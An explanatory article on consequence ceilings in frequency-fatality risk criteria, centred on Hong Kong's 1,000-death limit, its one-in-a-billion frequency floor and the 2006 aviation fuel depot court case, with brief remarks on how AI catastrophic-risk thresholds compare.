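# Fatality Ceilings in Risk Criteria: Accidents Judged Intolerable at Any Frequency

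## How frequency-fatality diagrams judge large accidents

A consequence ceiling is a rule in some safety criteria that sets a maximum death toll for a single accident. Regulators draw it on a frequency-fatality diagram, a chart they use to judge chemical plants, gas depots, dams and similar hazards by how often an accident there might kill a given number of people. On most of these diagrams, an accident of any size is tolerable if it is rare enough. A few authorities, however, treat accidents above a certain size as unacceptable however rare they are. Hong Kong sets this limit at 1,000 deaths. Engineers devised these criteria for industrial accidents, but people who work on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) now discuss scenarios with millions or billions of deaths, and the criteria are one of the few places where governments have written down how they treat very large and very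 unlikely losses of life.

### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills one exposed person. It is the probability that an accident happens in a given year multiplied by the probability that the accident would kill someone at a given spot. An explosion expected once in 10,000 years that would kill one in ten people at a certain distance gives each person there an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 per year. The Hong Kong Planning Department's *Miscellaneous Planning Standards and Guidelines* (2025) set this figure as the maximum outside the fence of a hazardous installation. For comparison, they put the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident at about 1 in 10,000.

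Societal risk is the risk of accidents that kill many people at once, counted over the whole exposed population. It can rise while individual risk stays the same. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. A country with 1,000 such cars can expect one death in a hundred years, while a country with 10 million can expect 100 deaths every year, although no individual driver is worse off. If a developer builds a housing estate beside a gas depot, one explosion could kill more people, but the risk at each point on the map stays the same, so a limit on individual risk alone would not reflect the change.

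### From accident scenarios to an F-N curve

The F-N curve is the usual way to show societal risk. It plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Both axes are logarithmic because frequencies and death tolls each range over many powers of ten.

Suppose analysts find three ways a gas depot could kill people outside its fence. A small fire would kill 2 people and is expected 100 times in a million years. An explosion would kill 20 people and is expected 20 times in a million years. A gas cloud that drifts over the neighbouring flats and ignites would kill 200 people and is expected twice in a million years.

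F(N) is the frequency of accidents with N *or more* deaths, so the frequencies are added from the largest accident down. Only the gas cloud kills 200 people, so F(200) is 2 per million years. The explosion and the gas cloud both kill at least 20, so F(20) is 20 + 2 = 22. All three accidents kill at least 2, so F(2) is 122. The curve is flat between these points because no listed scenario kills an intermediate number of people. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* builds a two-accident example in the same way and adds that the area under the curve equals the expected deaths per year, provided the axes are linear rather than logarithmic. For the depot, the expected deaths are 2 × 100 + 20 × 20 + 200 × 2 = 1,000 per million years, or an average of one death every thousand years.

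The depot's expected deaths per year are a single number, which doesn't show how the risk is split between small and large accidents. A workshop that kills one person every thousand years has the same expected deaths as the depot, and so does a plant that kills a thousand people once in a million years. Authorities who care about the difference need a criterion that applies to the whole frequency-fatality curve.

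### The criterion line

A criterion line marks the highest frequency that an authority tolerates for each N. In its simplest form the rule is

F(N) ≤ C/N^a, for every N.

*C* is the frequency tolerated for accidents with at least one death, and *a* sets how fast the tolerated frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. On logarithmic axes, the rule is a straight line with slope −*a*. The table compares the depot with two such lines, both with *C* at 0.001 per year. All figures in the table are per million years.

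| Deaths N | Frequency of the scenario | F(N) | Limit at slope −1 | Limit at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 122 | 500 | 250 |
| 20 | 20 | 22 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.025 |

With a slope of −1, the product F × N stays constant along the line, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. TU Delft calls such a line risk neutral. With a slope of −2, that accident must be a hundred times as rare, so the criterion penalises large accidents out of proportion to their size. The Dutch criterion for hazardous installations has this slope and the same C as the table. Our depot passes everywhere on the line with slope −1. On the line with slope −2, it passes at 2 deaths but exceeds the limit about ninefold at 20 and eightyfold at 200.

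The running total affects whether the risk is judged tolerable. Ten pipes, each able to kill 200 people once in a million years, would each fall below the slope −1 limit of 5 per million years if an operator could present them one by one. Together they bring F(200) to 10 per million years, twice the limit. TU Delft points out that risk matrices, the coloured grids of likelihood and severity that many industries use for quick ranking, generally don't protect against splitting up risks in this way.

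The steeper slope is usually justified on the ground that people mind the loss of 1,000 lives in one explosion more than 1,000 separate deaths on the roads. It can also be derived by calculation. A Dutch committee on flood defences, whose method TU Delft describes, proposed a national limit on the expected deaths per year plus k times their standard deviation. Suppose there are M independent sites, each with a small yearly probability p of an accident that kills N people. If accidents are rare across all the sites together, the standard deviation of the national toll is close to N√(Mp), which is much larger than the expected toll. If k standard deviations may not exceed an allowance A, then p can be at most C/N², where C = A²/(k²M). This is a criterion line with slope −2. With k = 3, an allowance of 3 and 1,000 sites, C is 0.001, the Dutch value. A country with ten times as many sites would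 need a C ten times lower to keep the same national limit.

The word "aversion" can mislead here because, in decision theory, *risk aversion* means preferring a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss. According to *Risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria*, a report from the University of California, Los Angeles, a boundary steeper than −1 expresses a weaker attitude, and a boundary that bends expresses that weaker attitude as well as a straight one does, provided its slope stays steeper than −1 throughout. On this account, a line that drops suddenly is no stranger than one that descends steadily, but it needs a reason for dropping where it does.

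There is also little agreement about where the line should lie. A famous early diagram came from a petrochemical storage project in Tokyo Bay. According to TU Delft, the engineers plotted the estimated risks of existing works around the world, assumed that society had accepted them, and used the resulting line to persuade the regulator that the new tanks were safe enough. The upper lines later set by authorities, which the consultancy Risktec compares in *Societal risk criteria*, differ by a factor of more than 100. Risktec doubts the merits of the Dutch line because it is so restrictive.

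Andrew Evans and N. Verlander published a more basic objection to the method in 1997, which Evans and Høj (2023) restate in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. The test uses only the point where F(N) is largest relative to the limit and ignores the rest of the curve. For the depot on the gentler line, that point is the explosion, where the ratio is 22/50, or 0.44. Removing the small fire would cut expected deaths by a fifth but leave that ratio unchanged.

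The test's result can also depend on how the same hazards are divided into systems. Evans and Høj take one system that kills 10 people with a frequency of 0.1 per year and another that kills 100 with a frequency of 0.01. Each lies exactly on the line 1/N. If they are treated as one system with a doubled allowance, 2/N, the highest ratio of actual to allowed frequency falls from 1 to 0.55, well within the limit. Evans and Verlander would prefer regulators to minimise average harm, with a weighting for large accidents if society wants one. The objection is strongest against an authority that ranks projects by their distance from the line or treats the line as a complete account of what matters, and weaker against one that uses it as a first screen.

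### Unacceptable, ALARP, acceptable

Most authorities that use these diagrams draw two lines on them. Risk is unacceptable above the upper line and acceptable below the lower one. The area between them is the ALARP region, where the authority tolerates risk only if the operator has reduced it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable".

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explained the reasoning in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). At the top of its scheme, HSE applies what it calls an equity-based criterion: everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. An activity that breaches this criterion is unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Heavy spending on safety does not excuse a breach. For major chemical sites, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP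 Decisions in COMAH* states that an operator in the intolerable region cannot demonstrate that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and must act to reduce them.

Costs and benefits carry more weight further down the diagram, in the ALARP region, where an operator has to weigh the cost of each further safety measure against what it would achieve. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million for this purpose. At that rate, eliminating all of the invented depot's 0.001 expected deaths per year would be worth £1,000 a year, which would pay for very little engineering. Regulators can favour safety by requiring a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and HSE also considers higher values appropriate for risks that people are strongly averse to. Even so, a calculation based on expected deaths will rarely justify heavy spending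 to prevent a disaster with a tiny frequency.

HSE criticises pure cost-benefit reasoning partly because it sets no upper bound on risk, whereas society regards some risks as unacceptable because they are too likely, or because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". A consequence ceiling rests on the same idea, but HSE does not specify a death toll. It also describes its numerical criteria for fatal risks as guidelines to be used with common sense. Dutch practice is similarly flexible, as local authorities must give reasons whether or not an installation exceeds the line.

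### Where the line stops

The formula C/N^a gives a permitted frequency for every number of deaths N, even numbers larger than the population around the plant, of the country, or of the Earth. A logarithmic axis has no natural right-hand end either, so someone has to decide where the line stops, and it can stop in three ways.

An authority can make the sloping line drop vertically at a chosen death toll. This consequence ceiling makes everything to its right unacceptable at any frequency. An authority can instead level the line off, so that it tolerates the same frequency for every larger toll. Australian dam engineers use this method, called horizontal truncation. In other cases, the line runs to the edge of the diagram, and there is no rule beyond it.

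The choice can change whether an accident is judged acceptable. On a diagram with C at 0.001 and a slope of −1, the sloping line permits 5,000 deaths at most once in five million years, so an accident that would kill 5,000 people once in ten million years passes. A ceiling is stricter than the line, and one at 1,000 deaths would make this accident unacceptable. If the diagram ends at 1,000 deaths, the authority has left open whether the accident is acceptable. Horizontal truncation is more lenient than the line, and truncation at once in a million years would let the accident pass even if it were nine times as frequent, which the sloping line would not allow.

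For a gas depot the differences seldom matter, because few depots could kill 5,000 people. They matter more for AI, but its regulators have mostly not drawn frequency-fatality diagrams. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers of the most advanced models rely chiefly on capability thresholds. These specify what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply, and developers use them as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. Where legislators have put numbers on severity, they have set a minimum. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) summarises California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act as counting a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. That definition does not distinguish an accident that kills 51 people from one that kills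 five billion.

The Hong Kong diagram has a ceiling at 1,000 deaths, and its printed axis ends at 10,000. A million deaths is a thousand times the ceiling, and a billion is a million times the ceiling. Does a limit drawn for chlorine stores and gas tanks prohibit any activity with a minute chance of killing that many people? Should the sloping line continue to those numbers instead, or should someone judge such activities case by case?

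## Hong Kong's 1,000-death limit and its effect on siting

Hong Kong's consequence ceiling grew out of a shortage of land. By the 1980s the territory stored liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), chlorine and explosives close to dense housing and had little empty land to which it could move either the stores or the residents. In December 1986 the government formed the Coordinating Committee on Land-use Planning and Control relating to Potentially Hazardous Installations (CCPHI) to coordinate its departments' work on such sites. An installation counts as potentially hazardous if it holds at least a threshold quantity of a dangerous substance. The Planning Department sets the threshold at 25 tonnes for LPG, 10 tonnes for chlorine (or any amount kept in one-tonne drums) and 10,000 tonnes for petrol. Explosives factories and government explosives depots qualify regardless of quantity.

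### From interim guidelines to the present version

CCPHI judges these sites against a set of risk guidelines, and accounts differ on when the first version appeared. *A Three-Decade Review of Risk Management Efforts in Hong Kong* (2020), by Hung and Lee of Hong Kong's Environmental Protection Department, gives early 1990. Two chapters from the government's yearbooks, both titled *The Environment* and written nearer the time, point to 1988. One, from about 1992, mentions more than four years' experience with interim guidelines that officials had used since 1988. The other, from a mid-1990s edition, gives the same year.

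Most likely, officials began using the guidelines in 1988 and the government published them in 1990. In the chapter covering 1990, *The Environment*, the government reports that it "has now adopted" interim guidelines and that CCPHI has endorsed the part on societal risk.

The interim diagram had only two regions, acceptable and unacceptable, but it already included the 1,000-death ceiling. According to Hung and Lee, the rule was that an accident with 1,000 deaths must not occur more often than once in a billion years. The interim guidelines covered new installations, extensions of existing ones, and new development nearby.

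In 1993 the government adopted a final version of the guidelines, which added an ALARP region and extended coverage to existing installations. The ceiling could now oblige the government to empty a tank or move a depot, as well as to reject a new project. The guidelines became part of Chapter 12 of the Hong Kong Planning Standards and Guidelines in 1994 and remain in the December 2025 edition.

### The two lines and the vertical drop

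Both criterion lines on the official diagram have a slope of −1, and the lower line lies at one hundredth of the upper line's frequency. The table gives points on each line as yearly frequencies of accidents with N or more deaths.

| Deaths N | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
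| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |

Hong Kong considers any accident that would kill more than 1,000 people unacceptable if its frequency is above 1 in a billion per year. It treats accidents less frequent than that as not credible. On a graph of frequency against deaths, the limit is a vertical line at 1,000 deaths that ends at the 1 in a billion frequency.

In the notation C/N^a, the upper line has C = 0.001 and a = 1, so it is risk neutral up to the ceiling. At 1,000 deaths, the tolerated frequency falls a thousandfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion. The upper line gives extra weight to large accidents only through this drop.

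The ALARP region also ends at 1,000 deaths. Suppose a chlorine store could kill 990 people once in 200 million years. At 990 deaths, the lower line is at about once in 99 million years, so the risk is acceptable and the operator need do nothing more. If the toll were 1,010 at the same frequency, the risk would be unacceptable, with no ALARP band where the operator could argue about cost. Nobody can predict the toll of a chlorine cloud to within 20 people, so a site near the ceiling may pass or fail on an assumption about the wind or how many residents are at home.

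A steeper line can reach the same point without a sudden drop. The Dutch criterion, with the same C and a slope of −2, permits accidents with 1,000 or more deaths at 0.001/1,000², which is also 1 in a billion per year. For 100 deaths, the Dutch limit is 1 in 10 million and Hong Kong's is 1 in 100,000. Hong Kong therefore permits accidents that kill dozens or hundreds of people at much higher frequencies, until its limit drops abruptly at 1,000 deaths.

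### Why Hong Kong wanted a ceiling

The Planning Department says the vertical line is meant to avoid major disasters with more than 1,000 deaths. This describes the rule but gives no reason for setting the limit at 1,000 rather than 500 or 5,000.

Hung and Lee link the ceiling to crowding. In mid-2019 Hong Kong had 6,880 people per square kilometre of land, and only about a quarter of the land was built up. If nearly everyone lives in that quarter, the average density there is about 27,500 per square kilometre, and a circle 110 metres in radius holds roughly 1,000 people. A gas cloud could therefore reach the ceiling without travelling far. In a town with a tenth of that density, the same cloud would threaten a tenth as many people, and a limit of 1,000 deaths would seldom affect a decision.

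The government gave a second reason when it announced the interim guidelines. The yearbook chapter covering 1990 describes a "risk aversion" approach to accidents that could involve many people, under which the acceptable frequency falls as the potential consequences grow. This supports any line that slopes downwards, but justifying a vertical line also requires the claim that, past some size, no credible frequency is low enough to be acceptable.

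Land use is the reason that best fits a vertical line. Hung and Lee write that the cut-off is particularly important in Hong Kong because it prevents hazardous installations from being built close to populated areas, and homes from being built close to the installations. A limit on individual risk cannot do this, because individual risk stays the same when more people move in beside a gas store. A sloping line on societal risk would account for the extra residents, but an operator could offset them with better valves and alarms. Under the ceiling, such measures are enough only if they make the accident too rare to count as credible, so in most cases the planner has to keep people and the store apart.

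The rules for LPG filling stations follow similar reasoning on a smaller scale. The Planning Department generally asks for 55 metres between a station and high-rise housing, schools or hospitals, but only 15 metres for low-density housing. The fire would be the same in both cases, so the larger distance presumably reflects how many people a high-rise block holds and how hard it is to get them out.

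### Administrative and statutory force

The guidelines have two kinds of official force. The older is administrative and comes from the Planning Standards. Officials draw a consultation zone with a radius of up to one kilometre around each hazardous installation. Anyone proposing a development in the zone that would add residents or workers must submit it to CCPHI, which compares the result with the guidelines and does not normally approve sizeable developments. No statute gives CCPHI this power, but departments take its advice when they change the permitted use of land or sell a site.

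CCPHI expects three documents for each installation: a hazard assessment that estimates the risks, a planning study of present and future building in the neighbourhood, and an action plan setting out what officials will do to reduce the risk. Hung and Lee report that CCPHI must endorse all three before a new installation can operate.

The risk guidelines later gained statutory force through Hong Kong's Environmental Impact Assessment Ordinance, which took effect in 1998 and requires certain kinds of project to obtain an environmental permit. The government sets out the assessment criteria in the Environmental Protection Department's *Technical Memorandum on Environmental Impact Assessment Process*, issued under the ordinance. Annex 4 of the memorandum makes meeting the risk guidelines the only criterion for hazard to human life, and it reproduces the diagram with the ceiling. To win approval,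 an assessment report must show that the project can meet all the relevant criteria and that the remaining impacts are acceptable. A project that needs a full assessment cannot get its permit without an approved report.

The ordinance covers the manufacture, storage, use and transport of dangerous goods, and it can reach stores too small to count as potentially hazardous installations. It does not normally require reassessment of stores that existed before the law, unless a new project's assessment includes them. CCPHI deals with existing installations, but it has to act through planning and licensing. When one of these sites cannot meet the guidelines, the committee looks for measures to reduce the risk, so a breach does not automatically lead to closure.

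### How strictly officials apply the limit

Officials at the Environmental Protection Department wrote in the early 1990s that the guidelines were not rigid standards. The officials saw them as a way to focus decisions and to ensure that any choice to contravene them was made at a suitably senior level. Some of this flexibility remains. The Planning Standards let applicants who believe they merit special consideration ask CCPHI for special approval while the studies of an installation are unfinished. By its own terms, the technical memorandum is a guide for the Director of Environmental Protection, who follows it "according to the circumstances of a case".

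In 1999, three engineers who had worked on adapting the guidelines for landslides reported that officials had often applied the guidelines for hazardous installations fairly rigidly, and that the cut-off at 1,000 deaths had proved very stringent. A. B. Reeves had carried out the study for ERM-Hong Kong's *Landslides and Boulder Falls from Natural Terrain* (1998), and K. K. S. Ho and D. O. K. Lo had coordinated it for the government.

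The two accounts are compatible, because the officials explained what the guidelines allowed a decision-maker to do, while Reeves, Ho and Lo described what decision-makers did. The officials were also writing before the 1993 version and before the ordinance made the diagram a condition of approval. A senior official may still be free to permit a breach, but refusing is easier than taking personal responsibility for a project that could kill more than a thousand people.

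Consultants who prepare assessments also treat the unacceptable region as a firm limit. According to *Hazard to Life*, a chapter of one project's environmental assessment, a developer whose project falls in that region must reduce the risk "regardless of cost", or the authorities should not allow the project to be built or run.

### How an assessment meets the ceiling

A hazard assessment starts with a list of what could go wrong at the site. Specialists estimate the frequency of each event, such as an explosion or a drifting gas leak, and calculate how many people it would kill outside the fence. They count both the people who live and work nearby now and those future development would bring. They then use these results to draw an F-N curve and compare it with the guidelines.

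*Hazard to life*, a chapter from another environmental assessment, reports results for the Siu Ho Wan water treatment works on Lantau Island. The contour along which individual risk equals 1 in 100,000 per year did not reach the boundary of the project under assessment, so the project met the individual limit. Because the F-N curve lay in the ALARP region, however, the assessors had to carry out further analysis to show that the risk was as low as reasonably practicable.

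This invented example shows what happens close to the ceiling. A chlorine store has a bulk tank and some drums, and assessors find three accidents that matter. Frequencies in the table are per billion years.

| Accident | Deaths N | Frequency | F(N) | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking valve | 3 | 10,000 | 11,050 | 3,333 | 333,333 |
| Burst drum | 60 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 167 | 16,667 |
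| Ruptured bulk tank | 800 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 1,250 |

Every point lies between the two lines, so the store is in the ALARP region.

A developer proposes a housing estate downwind. Only the cloud from the bulk tank could reach it, but the estate would raise that cloud's death toll from 800 to 1,600. The frequency is still 50 per billion years. If the upper line continued past 1,000 deaths, it would permit 625 per billion years for an accident that kills 1,600, and the store would pass. Because the ceiling rules out any accident that kills more than 1,000 people, however rare, the estate and the store cannot both stand as planned.

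The owner might offer to make a rupture ten times as rare. That would be a large improvement on the sloping part of the diagram, but here it would leave the frequency at 5 per billion years, still five times too high. To get below the floor, the owner would have to make a rupture more than fifty times as rare and convince the assessors that the estimate was sound.

Reducing the death toll works much better. If a smaller tank halved the number of deaths, the worst accident would again kill 800 people, and the store would return to the ALARP region even if the tank ruptured just as often. The same happens if planners refuse permission for the estate. They could also move the store away from housing, or the owner could replace stored chlorine with a process that needs no tank.

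### Relocation, smaller stores and substitution

Hong Kong has used all these methods. The government once kept a large explosives depot on Stonecutters Island, close to the urban area. In 1997 it opened a replacement at Kau Shat Wan, on a part of Lantau Island with no land access. Hung and Lee note that engineers put the new depot in caverns with blast walls set into the rock, so that an explosion in one cavern should not set off the explosives in the next. The move reduced the number of people within reach of an explosion, and the walls limited how much could explode in a single accident.

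Water treatment works have a harder problem, because they need chlorine for disinfection and many of their customers live nearby. In the early 1990s the government replaced their bulk chlorine tanks with one-tonne drums or 50-kilogramme cylinders, improved handling and installed systems to absorb escaped gas. The yearbook chapter covering 1993, *The Environment*, reports that these measures were complete by the end of that year and that risk assessments then confirmed compliance with the guidelines. A works that switches to drums may hold as much chlorine as before, but one failed drum releases at most a tonne, which helps the works stay under the ceiling provided that several drums do not fail together.

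More recently the government has begun replacing stored chlorine with chlorine made on site. In the method that Hung and Lee describe, equipment at the works passes an electric current through brine to produce chlorine gas as needed. The works uses the gas at once, so it has no store of chlorine that could escape and needs no deliveries by road. Some works also use ozone or biological filtration to reduce the amount of chlorine they need. With less chlorine on site, the worst accident would kill fewer people, and planners would not have to keep the surrounding land thinly populated.

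If officials cannot reduce the risk enough by changing the installation, they can restrict how the surrounding land is used. The Planning Standards include measures such as rezoning land to reduce its future population, halting public housing projects that have no signed contracts, and clearing squatters. They also let officials refuse an operator permission to store more, or require the operator to store less. Because the city is short of homes, the ceiling also disadvantages people who would have lived on land near a gas or chlorine store.

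Officials also search remote, thinly populated areas for possible sites for future installations and draw a monitoring zone around each. If someone proposes to build in a zone, CCPHI can consider whether the development would make the site unsuitable for later use. Without this step, a new housing estate could rule out a site before anyone had applied to build a depot there.

### The fall in exposure since 1987

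The government measures its success mainly by the number of people whose individual risk from hazardous installations exceeds 1 in 100,000 per year, for which Hung and Lee give figures.

| Year | People exposed above 1 in 100,000 per year |
|---|---|
| 1987 | about 83,000 |
| 1995 | about 1,500 |
| 1998–99 | about 8,000 |
| 2000 | none |

Hung and Lee attribute the fall before 1995 to measures such as gas scrubbers at water treatment works and the relocation of oil and explosives depots. The number rose in the late 1990s because a growing population needed more water, and the works used more chlorine to disinfect it. Better raw water and changes in disinfection then helped bring the number to zero.

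The temporary rise shows that an installation can fall out of compliance. In 1998–99, 8,000 people were exposed to an individual risk above the limit of 1 in 100,000 per year, so some sites were in breach several years after the assessments had cleared the water treatment works. The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Risk Management of Potentially Hazardous Installations* now reports that all installations are within the guidelines, but it describes the work as a continuing process because stocks and nearby populations change.

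These figures measure individual risk, so they cannot show what the ceiling achieved. A site can breach the ceiling without adding anyone to the count. In the invented example, the new estate would take the worst accident to 1,600 deaths, but the tank rupture would expose each resident to a risk of at most 1 in 20 million per year, 1/200 of the individual limit. A small, frequent leak can put a few neighbours over the individual limit without coming near 1,000 deaths.

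The measures that reduced the count would have made sense even without a ceiling, because relocating a depot lowers individual risk, societal risk and expected deaths together. A criterion with only sloping lines might have led officials to the same decision. Hung and Lee do not list any projects that met both the individual limit and the sloping line but that officials rejected or redesigned only because the worst accident could kill more than 1,000 people. Such a list would be needed to isolate the ceiling's effect.

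## The one-in-a-billion floor beneath the limit

Hong Kong's vertical line at 1,000 deaths stops at a frequency floor of 1 in a billion per year. Hung and Lee describe accidents below this floor as "effectively non-credible". An operator can therefore meet the rule by showing either that no accident at the site could kill more than 1,000 people, or that the combined frequency of all accidents that could is below the floor.

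The floor determines how much the ceiling forbids. Without a floor, almost no gas store could be built near a crowded district, because almost any of them could kill more than 1,000 people in some chain of events, such as an airliner hitting the tank on a still night when every resident is at home. With a floor at 1 in a million, the drop at 1,000 deaths would disappear, because the sloping upper line already reaches that frequency there. In practice, "at any frequency" means at any frequency above once in a billion years. Hung and Lee note that the Netherlands uses the same cut-off.

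### The aviation fuel case

Hong Kong's courts had to decide how far down the diagram an assessor must look after the Airport Authority planned an aviation fuel depot beside a steel mill at Tuen Mun. The mill's owner went to court, and the Court of First Instance (2003), the Court of Appeal (2005) and the Court of Final Appeal (2006) each gave a judgment in *Shiu Wing Steel Limited v Director of Environmental Protection*.

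The authority wanted four tanks at first and up to twelve later. Each would be 40 metres across and 29 metres high and hold 35,000 cubic metres of fuel. A bund, a wall that contains spills, would surround them. Some processes at the mill next door ran at up to 1,300°C. Shiu Wing Steel feared that a tank might lose all its fuel at once, and that the fuel would surge over the bund, reach the mill and ignite.

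The authority's consultants had considered this accident and dismissed it, giving a reason to rule out each known cause of sudden tank failure. They wrote that Hong Kong does not have the rapid temperature changes that make steel brittle, and that a shutdown system would prevent overfilling. The builders would check the plates and welds, and the operator would monitor corrosion. A fire might tear off the roof and the top ring of plates, about a tenth of the tank's height, so the consultants took a 10% spill as the worst case. An aircraft crash could release more, but the site was not near the flight path.

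On 25 April 2002, the day before the consultants completed their report, the Director's officials agreed at a meeting that no calculation was needed for a total loss. The Director approved the report and issued the permit that August. In a briefing note on the same project, he described the 1,000-death limit as part of "the most stringent risk guideline in the world".

Yet the consultants' own report listed published estimates for a catastrophic tank failure, which ranged from once in 5 million years to once in 100,000 years for each tank. Those frequencies are 200 to 10,000 times the floor. A study that Shiu Wing Steel commissioned from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory estimated that the accident could kill almost 200 people at the mill. For 200 deaths, Hong Kong's upper line permits 5 accidents per million years, and the risk is acceptable only below 0.05 per million years. At the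 published rates, twelve tanks would have between 2.4 and 120 failures per million years. That range includes failures in which the fuel surges away from the mill or doesn't ignite. The laboratory calculated that the depot's risk was high in the ALARP region, whereas the consultants had found it acceptable. Experts from Shell and AEA Technology had defended the consultants, and all the parties agreed that the judges should not try to settle the technical dispute.

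The case was about whether an assessor may exclude a deadly accident because it seems too unlikely to consider. The 1,000-death ceiling was not at issue, since the predicted death toll was below 200.

Justice Burrell, who heard the case first, ruled that the consultants only had to calculate accidents that the Director judged worth calculating. He regarded the company's complaint as "largely technical in nature". The Court of Appeal also rejected the complaint, by two judges to one, but the majority held that the consultants only had to calculate accidents that experts predicted or expected at this depot. During the argument the Chief Judge raised the possibility of a Martian attack, and the parties agreed that assessors could ignore fanciful events. Justice Stone, who dissented, did not consider a total loss fanciful. It had happened at other depots, and he could imagine sabotage, lightning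 or subsidence of the reclaimed land causing it at this one.

In July 2006 the Court of Final Appeal ruled for the company. The judges distinguished an accident from its causes. The consultants had ruled out every cause they could foresee, but tanks elsewhere had failed for reasons nobody foresaw when those tanks were built. If similar tanks have emptied suddenly in the past, an assessor should start from how often that has happened and then adjust the figure for the new design.

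The judges also relied on the diagram, where an accident with 1,000 deaths is unacceptable even at 1 in a billion per year. Nobody would "expect" or "predict" an accident that rare, so an assessor who counts only expected accidents cannot tell whether a project meets the criterion. Officials also cannot place a risk in the acceptable region until somebody has calculated it.

The court quashed both the approval and the permit. It did not find the depot unsafe, and said nobody could know what the Director would decide once he had a proper assessment. The Airport Authority had warned that delay could lead to fuel rationing at the airport. The judges found insufficient evidence for this, and added that if an unacceptable risk came to light, the delay needed to remove it would have to be accepted.

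Hung and Lee report that since the judgment, assessors have had to consider every accident with a frequency above 1 in a billion per year, however unlikely it seems, and have done so in studies of explosives, chlorine containers and oil terminals. The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department still requires a hazard assessment only for projects where risk to life is a key issue. Within an assessment, though, the floor matters more than it did before 2006, because consultants can no longer exclude an accident on professional judgement without an estimate of its frequency.

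### Why rare accidents have to be added together

Suppose a waterworks has five chlorine tanks. The assessors treat a rupture by day and a rupture by night as separate scenarios, and they also separate summer from winter, which gives twenty scenarios in all. Each would kill more than 1,000 people, and each has a frequency of 1 in 10 billion per year, or 10⁻¹⁰. Taken singly, every scenario is at a tenth of the floor, and an assessor could drop all twenty. Together they come to

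20 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year,

which is twice the floor, so the waterworks breaches the limit.

The total frequency matters here, as it does at any point on an F-N curve, because the number of scenarios is partly the assessor's choice. Splitting each of the twenty scenarios by eight wind directions would give 160 scenarios with an average frequency of about 1 in 80 billion, without making anyone near the waterworks safer. An assessor therefore has to add the frequencies before comparing the total with the floor. According to Hung and Lee, officials now require this check when a study contains several events below the floor.

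However, the frequencies are added only within each site. If fifty sites in a city each had a total of 0.9 per billion years, all fifty would pass, but the city would face such disasters at a rate of 45 per billion years. Evans and Høj's objection about dividing hazards into systems applies here too.

### Can anyone show a frequency of one in a billion?

Accident records alone cannot establish a frequency this low. If a type of tank has run for n tank-years without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n per year. Lowering that limit to one in a billion per year would take three billion failure-free tank-years, or a million identical tanks running for 3,000 years.

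So assessors estimate the frequency by multiplying several factors. A tank might rupture once in 100,000 years. One rupture in a hundred might release gas fast enough to form a large cloud, the wind might carry one cloud in ten towards the housing, and one time in ten enough people might be at home for more than 1,000 to die. Multiplied together, these give a frequency of 10⁻⁹ a year. Each factor may be reasonable, but the product is right only if the factors are independent and the assessor has missed no other route to the same disaster. In the fuel case, published figures for the first factor alone differed fiftyfold.

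Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more general objection. An expert who calculates a tiny probability has really calculated it on the assumption that the analysis is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the analysis. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The assessor supplies P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the analysis is sound, and the second half of the formula covers the case where it isn't. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hazard assessment contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the true frequency of the accident is 1 in 10,000 per year. The second half is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per year, a hundred times the floor. If the assessor had calculated a frequency of 1 in a billion, it would be only about 1% of the total, so lowering it to 1 in a trillion would barely change the total.

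| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Yearly frequency if it is flawed | Contribution to the total per year | Multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The top row is Ord and colleagues' example, in which a reported probability of one in a billion becomes just over one in a million.

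Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite hospital studies that imply dose errors in 1–2% of drug administrations, even though staff had every reason to be careful. Neither figure transfers directly to chemical engineering, and many errors are harmless. But an assessment can contain errors in its theory, model or arithmetic, and a long one has many places for them to occur.

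Their most telling example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. Before it began work, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation, close to Hong Kong's floor. Their argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. The corrected bound was lower, at 1 in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger, but the experts had missed it for years.

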